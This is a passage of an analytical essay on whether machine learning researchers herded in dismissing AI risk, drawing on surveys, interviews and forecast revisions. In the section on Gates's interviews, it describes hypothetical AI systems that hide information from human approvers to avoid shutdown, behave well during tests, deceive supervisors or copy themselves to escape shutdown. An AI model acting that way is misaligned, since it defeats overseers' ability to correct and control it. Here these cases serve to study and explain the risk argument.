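The percentages leave out people who did not take a side, who were fewer than 20% on every question.

A narrow majority agreed with each statement in the first two rows, and respondents on average expected a narrow majority. The guess about catastrophe was also almost exact. These accurate guesses are good evidence against a large hidden agreement about AGI among these researchers by mid-2022. If most of them had taken AGI seriously while supposing that their colleagues did not, the guesses in the first two rows would have been far too low.

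However, this accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The average guesses for all 32 statements fell between 35% and 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. Michael and colleagues note that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, and such guesses will be about right whenever opinion is evenly split. The average guess for catastrophe, 37%, was further from the middle, but average guesses were also between 35% and 38% for four statements that some area of NLP research was mostly on the wrong track. Actual agreement with those four ranged from 37% to 50%. Respondents may have assumed that only a minority would agree with any pessimistic statement, and happened to be right about catastrophe.

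An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by an average of 21 percentage points across the survey, and even the most accurate group was off by 18.5. The wide answer ranges account for part of this. Still, a researcher who thought only 10% of her colleagues found a catastrophe plausible had a reason to keep quiet, even if someone else's overestimate offset her error in the average.

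The average guess about revolutionary change was 16 points too low, which is the direction the herding charge predicts. But respondents also guessed 16 points too low on whether NLP research had been good for the world so far (89% agreed that it had, and the average guess was 73%). Few people would hide that opinion from their colleagues, so both gaps probably reflect the tendency to guess near the middle.

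Michael and colleagues argue that the survey's flaws should affect respondents' opinions and their guesses about others' opinions equally. The argument holds for vague wording, since respondents were guessing how others would answer the same questions. It is less convincing for the skewed sample, because respondents guessed about all active authors, while the actual figures cover only those who replied. If only 45% of all active authors considered AGI a priority, respondents overestimated their colleagues' interest by 11 points.

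The sample could have hidden a silent majority only if people who took AGI seriously were less likely to respond, which seems doubtful. The sample probably exaggerates the field's interest in AGI, because Americans were overrepresented. They were about twice as likely as Europeans to say that a model trained only on text could understand language (61% to 31%), and people who believed this were more likely to see progress toward AGI.

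### What the 36% agreed to

The catastrophe statement does not mention AGI or loss of control. In their comments, some respondents called the idea of AI causing a nuclear war ridiculous because nobody would give it the "big red button". Others thought that a mistake by an AI system with only a minor role in warning of attacks could be disastrous in a tense enough political situation. Someone who agreed with the statement for this reason could still reject every premise of the argument for AI risk except the first. Some respondents disagreed with the statement only because they thought all-out nuclear war was too high a threshold.

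Agreement was higher among women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the harm technology has already done to these groups, which is a different concern from misaligned AGI. The word "plausible" could also mean anything from barely possible to likely. Most who agreed with the statement also expected future NLP research to be good for the world.

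The result reached a wider public through Stanford's annual report on AI. Fortune (2023) wrote that 36% of the researchers were "warning" that AI decisions could lead to "nuclear-level catastrophe", but they had only agreed that such a catastrophe was plausible. The article made experts seem more alarmed than their answers showed, whereas coverage of Etzioni's poll had made them seem more dismissive.

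The survey also somewhat supports the simplest alternative to herding, that researchers judged AGI by what they saw AI systems do. Among those who considered AGI a priority, 74% thought recent work was a significant step toward it, compared with 37% of those who did not. Causation could run the other way, since someone who already cares about AGI may be quicker to see progress. But job sector, career stage and the other personal characteristics in the survey predicted opinions only weakly.

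### The mistake about scaling

Respondents' largest error was about scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more computing power and data. They guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought existing techniques, scaled up with the resources that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% thought so.

The tendency to guess near the middle cannot fully explain this error. Respondents guessed that 38% of their colleagues thought some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure drawn from linguistics, but 50% did. They therefore thought the less popular of the two views was more popular.

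This resembles pluralistic ignorance, but only mildly, because the average respondent thought opinion on scaling was about evenly split. However, respondents overestimated their colleagues' optimism about current methods, whereas the herding charge is that researchers overestimated one another's skepticism. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not represent the field. About three-quarters of respondents followed NLP on Twitter but only 18% posted routinely, so a few enthusiasts could have seemed like a large share of the field.

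Doubts about scaling affect the first premise of the argument for AI risk, that AGI is feasible soon enough to matter. Someone who thinks existing methods cannot solve all the problems of language, even with far more computing power, has a reason to expect AGI later. But many respondents must have rejected the strong claim about scaling and still seen recent large models as a significant step toward AGI.

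Most respondents (62%) also expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half from their peak within 30 years, and 30% expected this within ten. Some must have expected both this decline and progress toward AGI, so fear of another collapse did not always lead researchers to dismiss AGI.

### One subfield after GPT-3

The survey covers one subfield in 2022, two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model whose abilities surprised many researchers. NLP researchers saw this progress up close and may have become interested in AGI sooner than people working on vision or robotics. The results are therefore weak evidence about machine learning as a whole, and even weaker evidence about what researchers thought their colleagues believed in 2009 or 2015. If many researchers were privately worried in 2015, as Russell reported, they could have learned of one another's concern by 2022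 and so guessed their colleagues' views accurately in the survey.

The survey also cannot rule out an information cascade or deference, because a researcher who had adopted her colleagues' opinion would sincerely hold it and could accurately guess what they believed.

### Underclaiming

Samuel Bowman of New York University, who co-wrote the survey, had already described a norm that could make a whole field too pessimistic. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he argued that NLP researchers had become so wary of hype that they often made the best systems seem less capable than they were. He called this "underclaiming".

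One of his examples is a 2017 study showing that small automatic changes to a reading test could fool the best systems of the time. The top system scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 study as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and other papers made similar claims.

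Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers that analyzed language models at a major NLP conference in 2021. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. On one set of pronoun puzzles (Winograd schemas), BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a 2020 model scored 96%. A researcher who relied on these analysis papers would have had an outdated idea of what language models could do.

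Some of this was copying, since researchers repeated a conclusion without checking which systems it applied to. But the delay also had ordinary causes, because careful analysis takes time and older models make it easier to confirm earlier results. Bowman thought it rational to distrust impressive scores after so many had led to disappointment. Researchers who read the same outdated papers would also make similar mistakes without following one another's opinions.

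Bowman wrote that peer reviewers already policed overclaiming to a significant extent, and he urged researchers to hold negative claims to the same standard. If authors risk rejection for exaggerating a model's success but not for exaggerating its failure, we would expect the literature to lean toward pessimism. Bowman documented several misleading claims, but he did not measure how often underclaiming occurred or compare it with hype, which he thought was still common.

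Bowman also wrote that NLP papers rarely discussed catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that NLP researchers had had little contact with people working on those risks. This supports one part of the herding charge, that many researchers did not know the argument, at least in NLP. Bowman summarized the argument, including instrumental convergence, and judged that it was inconclusive but that straightforward attempts to refute it had failed. His paper passed peer review, so reviewers did not always block the subject, though he was an established professor writing mainly about something else.

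### Reviewers and workshops

In the August 2022 preprint on the Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of how misjudging other researchers' views can do harm: an early-career researcher may avoid a topic she considers important if she thinks the community does not value it and reviewers would reject it. Concerned researchers could easily read this as a finding about AGI, which the example did not mention. The survey had no question about avoiding topics, and the version published in 2023 leaves the example out.

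Such a researcher could also be right about her reviewers. Suppose one reviewer in five is hostile to work on AGI, each paper has three reviewers, and one hostile review is enough to get a paper rejected. About half of papers on AGI would be rejected for that reason alone (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), even though most of the field had no objection. A junior researcher might therefore avoid the subject even without pluralistic ignorance.

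Researchers could present work on AI safety at major venues several years before the survey. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five practical research problems concerning "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. The same month, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a workshop on reliability. Its call for papers (Steinhardt, 2016, *CfP*) gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples of where reliability mattered.

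The workshop moved to NeurIPS that December. The official abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, used the same examples but also included the question of how to deploy autonomous systems safely when human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible. CSER, which co-sponsored the workshop, counted 29 papers on AI safety and said that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. A report for the Future of Life Institute was positive about the amount of safety research at the conference and noted that the workshop had also covered long-term problems.

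A year later, in 2017, NeurIPS hosted a workshop called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence". Its abstract called it crucial for the AI community to find trustworthy answers about how to align systems with people's goals. Ian Goodfellow, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, gave a talk there titled *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*.

These workshops are evidence against the claim that alignment was taboo at machine learning conferences by 2017. They are weaker evidence about what reviewers would accept elsewhere, because workshops are usually easier to get into than the main program. The organizers may have emphasized reliability early on to make an unpopular subject respectable, or because they thought an unreliable car and a misaligned AGI posed related technical problems. The workshop descriptions do not show which motive mattered more.

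The evidence that researchers hid their interest is still anecdotal, such as the story about the postdoc and the professor who were secretly studying the same subject. Better evidence would include rejected papers and their reviews, but neither Bowman nor the Metasurvey collected any.

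## Interviews that put the arguments to machine learning researchers

The NLP Metasurvey recorded researchers' opinions, but not whether they knew the argument for AI risk or what they thought after hearing it. The best evidence on both comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates explained the arguments in conversation, listened to the objections and answered them, whereas Kruel had emailed researchers his questions about a decade earlier.

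### Who agreed to talk

Gates drew 92 of the interviewees from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. *Interviews*, the project's website, describes the 92 as randomly selected. The invitation offered payment for a conversation about how researchers saw AI and the future of the field. It did not mention safety, so it should not have especially attracted researchers who were already worried about AI risk.

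Few people agreed to be interviewed. Gates later recalled a response rate usually below 5%, and thought those who agreed tended to be friendly, sociable people who liked talking about their work, wanted to help or wanted the money. Such people may be more willing than their colleagues to consider a strange argument, and more reluctant to contradict the interviewer.

The interviewees were also mostly young, with a median age of about 30. Of the 97, 38 were doctoral students and only three were full professors. They are a reasonable group to search for people who had absorbed the field's attitude from their seniors, but they reveal little about the seniors.

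### The questions

Each video interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The three main questions roughly matched the first three premises of the argument for AI risk. Gates first asked whether and when people would build AI general enough to replace all current human jobs, including scientist and chief executive.

In the second question, on alignment, Gates described the claim that very capable systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this would be dangerous, then asked what the researcher thought of it. The example was an AI chief executive told to maximize profit, avoid exploiting people and limit side effects. Nobody knows how to write a mathematical objective that captures all of these instructions.

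The third question was about instrumental incentives, Gates's term for what instrumental convergence predicts. According to this argument, such systems would have a reason to prevent people from shutting them off or otherwise keeping them from their goals, which is also dangerous. In the example, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs human approval for each plan, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it leaves out of the memo whatever might make them refuse.

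Extinction is not part of either argument. A researcher could agree that such a system would be dangerous in the way a badly designed aircraft is, and still expect people to keep control of it. Researchers who agreed in these interviews were therefore agreeing to less than the whole argument for AI risk.

### How much they already knew

About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment, though many knew only the terms. In a June talk, Gates (2022) said that some knew of alignment from Twitter or a colleague, very few knew the details of either argument, and most had not thought about what the world might look like in 50 years.

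When Gates (2022) published *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a reader objected that many AI researchers knew the arguments well and had read at least part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates answered that this was true of the five recommended interviewees, who were generally more senior, but not of most people in the conference sample. Krueger and Bensinger had said from experience that many researchers did not know the arguments, and the interviews support this, at least for younger researchers.

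### How they responded

Of the 97 interviewees, 55 called the alignment argument valid at some point, 40 never did, and two gave no usable answer. The same number, 55, accepted the argument about instrumental incentives, while 36 rejected it and six gave no usable answer.

These totals generously count anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument. But 58 people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both. Counting those people as rejecting it would lower acceptance from 58% of the 95 who answered to at most 39%, or 37 people. The labels are also uncertain, because one person labeled most of the answers without blinding and Gates did not check them all. The safest reading is that opinion was divided and many people were undecided.

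Having heard of alignment before the interview made little difference to whether people accepted the alignment argument. Thirty of those who had not heard of it, a little over half, accepted the argument, compared with somewhat more than 60% of those who had. With groups this small, chance could easily produce such a gap.

Researchers who already knew of alignment were no harder to convince than newcomers, and *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) reports a weak tendency for them to be easier to convince. If they had studied the case for alignment and rejected it, they should have been harder to convince. But people who like an idea are more likely to remember its name, and few of those who recognized the word had studied the argument.

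Expectations about AGI mattered more. About 75% of interviewees said at some point that people would eventually build it, and a third of those expected it within 50 years. Interviewees who thought AGI would eventually be built were more likely to accept both arguments than those who thought it never would. The doubters' most common reason was that they could not see current progress leading to it, which is what we would expect under the simplest alternative to herding. But their doubts were not always firm. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it in the same interview.

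### Reasons and evasions

The interviewees raised many of the objections that well-known skeptics had published, usually in a less developed form. Some were better than others.

Among the most common replies to the alignment argument was that normal progress would solve the problem, although the answers grouped under this label were very different. The reply has some force, because a company can hardly sell an assistant that ignores its customers' wishes, so it has to pay for some alignment research. Gates doubted that this would be enough, given who was building the systems and what those builders wanted. A system could be aligned well enough to sell and still not be safe to trust with great power.

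Some researchers answered the premise that people may fail to correct a system in time by saying that developers would test it first. But a system with a reason to avoid being switched off also has a reason to behave well during tests. Gates normally raised that point only in the next question, so researchers who relied on testing had usually not heard it when they answered.

Interviewees objected to both arguments that nobody will give an AI such an objective, and LeCun had said much the same to Russell. This objection assumes what is in dispute unless someone explains how to write the right objective, because the alignment argument is that designers will not know how.

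**People or other AI systems will supervise it.** Gates replied that a system that reasons better than its supervisor might deceive it, and that a system facing physical shutdown might first copy itself over the internet. The objection is good for weak systems, and how long it holds depends on how quickly AI surpasses its supervisors.

**Perfect alignment isn't necessary.** This is a fair answer to the question as Gates worded it. A system may fail to do *exactly* what its designers intended and still do no more harm than an employee who slightly misunderstands an instruction. To rebut this, one has to show that small errors become large ones when a powerful system acts on them.

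**Humans have alignment problems too.** Some interviewees thought this limited how bad AI misalignment could be, since humanity has survived many powerful people with bad goals. Gates pointed out that most people have little power, and that humans share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI's values could be far stranger.

Other replies did not address the argument. Seventeen people said misuse of AI was a bigger problem, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Several people mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interviews. Someone choosing what to work on has to make such comparisons, but they don't show that any of the argument's premises are false. A few people answered that AI would not become conscious, but the argument does not require it to.

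Most of the common objections therefore engaged with a premise, as most of the published rebuttals did. Gates found these objections less carefully thought through than those of the five recommended interviewees. We would expect that from people working out an answer on the spot, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field had already examined the argument and settled on a reply.

### What lasted

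On July 29, 2022, Gates emailed three follow-up questions to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take a new action at work.

The 51% who reported a lasting effect include people who had not accepted the alignment argument, so the figure doesn't measure how many people the argument convinced. Of those who had accepted it, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the skeptics may have become more worried afterward, but others may just have found the conversation interesting. About three of the 12 people who took a new action had not accepted the alignment argument, and none of the 12 had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

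In the later interviews, Gates asked people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of the 58 with recorded answers (41%) said yes. Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated. If everyone without a recorded answer had said no, the share would fall to 25%. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later, so they probably weren't just being polite in the moment, although they gave both answers to the same person.

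All these figures come from people who heard only one side, from a friendly and well-prepared advocate. Gates thought the relationship between interviewer and researcher "substantially influences openness to discussion", apart from how persuasive the arguments were. No comparison group heard an equally friendly skeptic, who might have changed just as many minds in the other direction.

Six years earlier, Scott Alexander had run an experiment with a comparison group, on readers of his blog rather than researchers. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) assigned more than three thousand readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued for taking AI risk seriously, and the fifth was about whether we live in a simulation. Readers' average concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and the four groups that read about AI risk were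 more concerned afterward than the fifth. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month.

A commenter objected that readers could tell which essays were meant to persuade them and may have raised their scores out of politeness. The readers were also fans of a writer who took AI risk seriously, and 60% already knew the debate fairly well. Still, the experiment suggests that an essay on AI risk changes opinions slightly and that most of the change lasts at least a few weeks. It gives no reason to expect that reading such an essay would have changed many skeptical researchers' minds.

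### Eminence and skepticism

If researchers dismissed AI risk out of deference to eminent skeptics, the more eminent interviewees should be at least as dismissive as the rest. Gates compared interviewees by h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Those who rejected the arguments had lower h-indices on average. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to have higher ones, though Gates calls this effect "not strong". People who accepted both arguments also tended to work at higher-ranked universities.

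This is weak evidence against the idea that a skeptical elite had credulous followers. However, the median h-index in the sample was only 8, so even most of its better-cited members were not famous. The people to whom a doctoral student might have deferred, such as LeCun or Ng, were much more prominent. The pattern would also fit the model of reputational herding in which a strong reputation frees people to trust their own judgment.

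It may also be due to chance. The analysis tested more than 350 correlations between interviewees' characteristics and their answers, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would make about 18 look significant at the usual 5% level, and roughly that many did, none of them involving the h-index.

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, had the opposite impression. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, he writes that more senior people were more likely to dismiss the problem quickly (Hobbhahn, 2022). He suggests that their status depended on their existing research, that they were less inclined to listen to a student, and that they had seen many waves of hype end in disappointment. Only the last of these is a reason to doubt AGI. He had spoken to only a handful of professors and warned against treating his impression as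 strong evidence.

### Field's survey of experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports a later survey in which he asked experts directly how well they knew the ideas behind the argument. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and reports the answers of 111. These respondents were mostly academics, and about a tenth worked on AI safety. He built his list of opinions partly from 42 of Gates's interviews, using the language model Claude to extract the main objections.

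About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of it, but his detailed results show otherwise.) A larger share, 47%, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

Failing to recognize a term is poor evidence that someone doesn't know the idea. In the same survey, 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard tool of machine learning. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so a good number accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing its name.

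Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry. The first group knew less about AI safety concepts, and Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

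His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Part of this correlation probably came from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were worried. People may also have learned the terms because they were already worried.

Of the sample, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Like the signers of the Puerto Rico letter, many endorsed caution without predicting a catastrophe.

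Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages: one by Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a news story that did not mention AGI. No passage clearly changed participants' opinions. Field takes this as a sign of stable worldviews, but only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a change as small as the one Alexander found. A long conversation may also change opinions more than a short text does. These experts were answering after ChatGPT had made AI risk a public controversy, so their answers may not show what researchers knew before 2023.

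### When ignorance is herding

Gates's interviews make it hard to argue that machine learning researchers in general had considered the argument for AI risk and rejected it. Many had never heard it in detail, and about half of those new to it found its central claims plausible when they did. But they may have had a lot else to read, and their ignorance counts as herding only if the field's attitude kept them from looking into the argument.

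Some of what the interviewees said suggests herding. Many assumed that leading companies, governments or society at large were handling the problem or eventually would, much as Krueger had trusted other researchers before 2012. They were deferring to others, though an interviewee who studied image recognition had no special duty to check the argument herself.

Gates also asked 41 people how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to change. Eighteen wanted them to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 wanted them to have better opinions about AGI. If many researchers wish the others cared more, they may be underestimating one another, as in pluralistic ignorance. But "ethics or safety" included fairness and privacy, and another 13 people said AI was overhyped.

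The interviewees' reasons for not working on alignment were mostly ordinary. Of the 55 who discussed it, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all 13 wanted to learn more first or needed a specific problem or an incentive. The others had different priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples in existing systems. Russell had told GiveWell in 2014 that the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, and eight years later many researchers still did not know where to start.

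Hobbhahn heard more about reputation from the academics he met, who knew that working on AI safety might make it harder to publish or be taken seriously. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how to interpret what a neural network is doing, than when he began with extinction. Even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did, and many preferred to describe their existing research as AI safety. Fear for their reputations could explain why such people stayed silent, but not why others had never heard the argument.

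The pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* gave introductory readings to 28 researchers chosen at random from authors at major conferences. The researchers preferred technical pieces written for a machine learning audience, mostly by machine learning researchers, to philosophical ones. They may have been deferring to members of their own field, but they also complained about speculation and asked for empirical evidence, as people with an experimental scientist's standards would. There was little evidence of instrumental incentives to show them. Gates conceded in the June 2022 talk that such incentives were not arising in current systems, and thought those systems did not yet reason well enough to have them.

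## Researchers' shrinking forecasts for human-level AI

Gates's interviewees were more open to the argument for AI risk if they expected people to build AGI. The longest record of machine learning researchers' AGI forecasts comes from surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. The combined forecast for human-level AI fell from 45 years away in the first survey to 24 years away in the third, with most of the drop between 2022 and 2023. Anyone who suspects herding can argue that a consensus that could change so quickly never had much basis.

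### The surveys

Yudkowsky took his forecasts of 44 and 121 years from the first survey, though later publications give slightly different figures. For that survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace's team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. The team surveyed researchers from the same two conferences again in 2022 and added four more publication venues in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares all three surveys.

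Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility rather than adoption. Respondents also answered Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run outcomes, with the worst outcome now worded "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

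| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation | Median chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061, 45 years away | 2136, 120 years away | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060, 38 years away | 2164, 142 years away | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (about 14%) | 2047, 24 years away | 2116, 93 years away | 5% |

A further survey followed in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

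Grace's team got these dates by fitting a smooth curve to the three year-and-probability pairs each respondent gave, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. The average also hides a lot of disagreement. In 2016, according to Slate Star Codex, several respondents were practically certain of high-level machine intelligence by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100. We would expect less spread if researchers had been copying one another's dates, but they could have disagreed about the year and still shared a feeling that AGI was too far off to discuss.

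Regional differences in the forecasts do suggest social influence. In all three surveys, people who earned their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than people who earned theirs in North America. Both groups published at the same conferences and could see the same results, but they may have absorbed different attitudes from their teachers and peers, or understood the question differently.

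### Two questions, seventy years apart

In the 2016 survey, respondents put the full automation of occupations 75 years after high-level machine intelligence. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey. Yet full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

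Grace and colleagues do not know why. The order of the questions may have contributed, as one of Yudkowsky's readers suggested, since people who forecast full automation had just estimated when several specific jobs, including AI research, would be automated. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those who expected a war or a collapse had a reason to give a later date for full automation.

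Scott Alexander suggested that researchers understand the difficulty of their own work in detail but picture other work only vaguely. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to write a bestselling novel in 26 years and do AI research in about 80. His suggestion could explain why researchers gave later dates when thinking about occupations, but not why they expected full automation some 40 years after the automation of AI research, the hardest job on the list.

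A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the others gave its probability by fixed years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. A researcher with a worked-out forecast would give much the same answer either way.

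These gaps are better evidence than the 2023 revision that researchers' opinions were shallow, because the facts about AI were the same for everyone who took a given survey. But researchers can form shallow opinions without taking them from others.

### Was the revision too large?

The case for herding rests on timing. Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, while language models improved enormously, and then moved 13 years earlier in about fifteen months. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and the people who knew the technology best should have been the least surprised by what followed. On this reading, researchers changed their forecasts only when everyone else began talking about AGI, and had not been following the evidence at all.

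Researchers may instead have shortened their forecasts because they had new evidence. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 could do many things that earlier systems could not. Researchers who had doubted AGI because their systems were weak should have changed their minds when the systems improved, as Bengio did in 2023.

The size of the revision is consistent with this. In 2022 the combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. Linear interpolation gives about 33% by 2047, and the 2023 respondents raised that to 50%. By Bayes' rule, going from 33% to 50% takes evidence that is only twice as likely if high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2047 as if it does not. GPT-4 could easily have been that informative. The forecast was so spread out that a modest change in probability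 moved its midpoint by 13 years.

The forecasts for particular abilities are harder to explain as a response to evidence. Of 32 milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Many of the milestones were expected within a few years, so their dates could not move much. But between 2016 and 2023, the forecast for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier, while 15 of the 18 milestones that researchers had also dated in 2016 moved later. That looks more like a change of mood than a forecast based on what systems could do. Still, the respondents were different people, and laboratories may have lost interest in some of the older milestones, such as beating people at Angry Birds.

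Other surveys also suggest that forecasts were stable for a long period. Müller and Bostrom had found dates between 2040 and 2050 for a less demanding standard. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey from late 2019, machine learning researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among a small group who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, who gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, as one would expect of people who chose to attend it.

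### Forecasters outside the field

A better test is to compare machine learning researchers with outsiders. If herding had kept the researchers from seeing the evidence, outsiders who had taken AGI seriously for years should have needed to revise their forecasts less.

Other forecasters revised their estimates just as heavily. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model that estimated when training a human-level system would become affordable, using the human brain and other biological systems as reference points. Grace and colleagues list the model's median as 2052 and Cotra's own 2022 estimate as 2040. They also report that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

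The largest recent surprise came to the AI Futures Project, whose members are among the people most worried about AI. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development and quickly becomes superintelligent. On August 16, 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected such AI soonest, had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now also saw a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

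Their main reason was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, run in August, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

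Sentinel, a forecasting group, also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

| Forecaster | Earlier date | Revised date | Years away, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) | 38, then 24 |
| Cotra's model, then her own estimate | 2052 (in 2020) | 2040 (in 2022) | 32, then 18 |
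| Metaculus | 2039 (in 2023) | 2031 (in 2025) | 16, then 6 |
| Kokotajlo | Before 2029 (in August 2026) | 2027 (in November 2026) | About 2, then about 1 |
| Sentinel | 2031 | About 2028 (in November 2026) | 5, then 2, counting from 2026 |

These forecasters defined the event differently and were reacting to different news, so their dates are not comparable, but the proportional changes are more informative. Machine learning authors' estimates of the remaining time fell by a little over a third, Cotra's by more than two-fifths, and Metaculus's by more than half. If a fast revision shows that a forecast was never well grounded, then the concerned researchers' forecasts were not well grounded either. The simpler explanation for the revisions is that AI progress surprised nearly everyone.

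The concerned forecasters may have been herding too. They read one another's work, and the AI Futures Project relied heavily on one report. But they also lengthened their forecasts when the evidence called for it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

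Outsiders have not consistently forecast AI progress better than experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites findings from 2023 that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and that experts had underestimated it even more. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over a later 18-month period and found the opposite order. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, as Todd said he had too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted about as well as those who expected it sooner.

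Superforecasters are a useful comparison because most of them have no career in AI to protect. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the study's AI experts. The superforecasters may have deferred to what they thought experts believed, or been wrong for other reasons. But their answers show that intelligent people could dismiss AI risk without any pressure from machine learning conferences.

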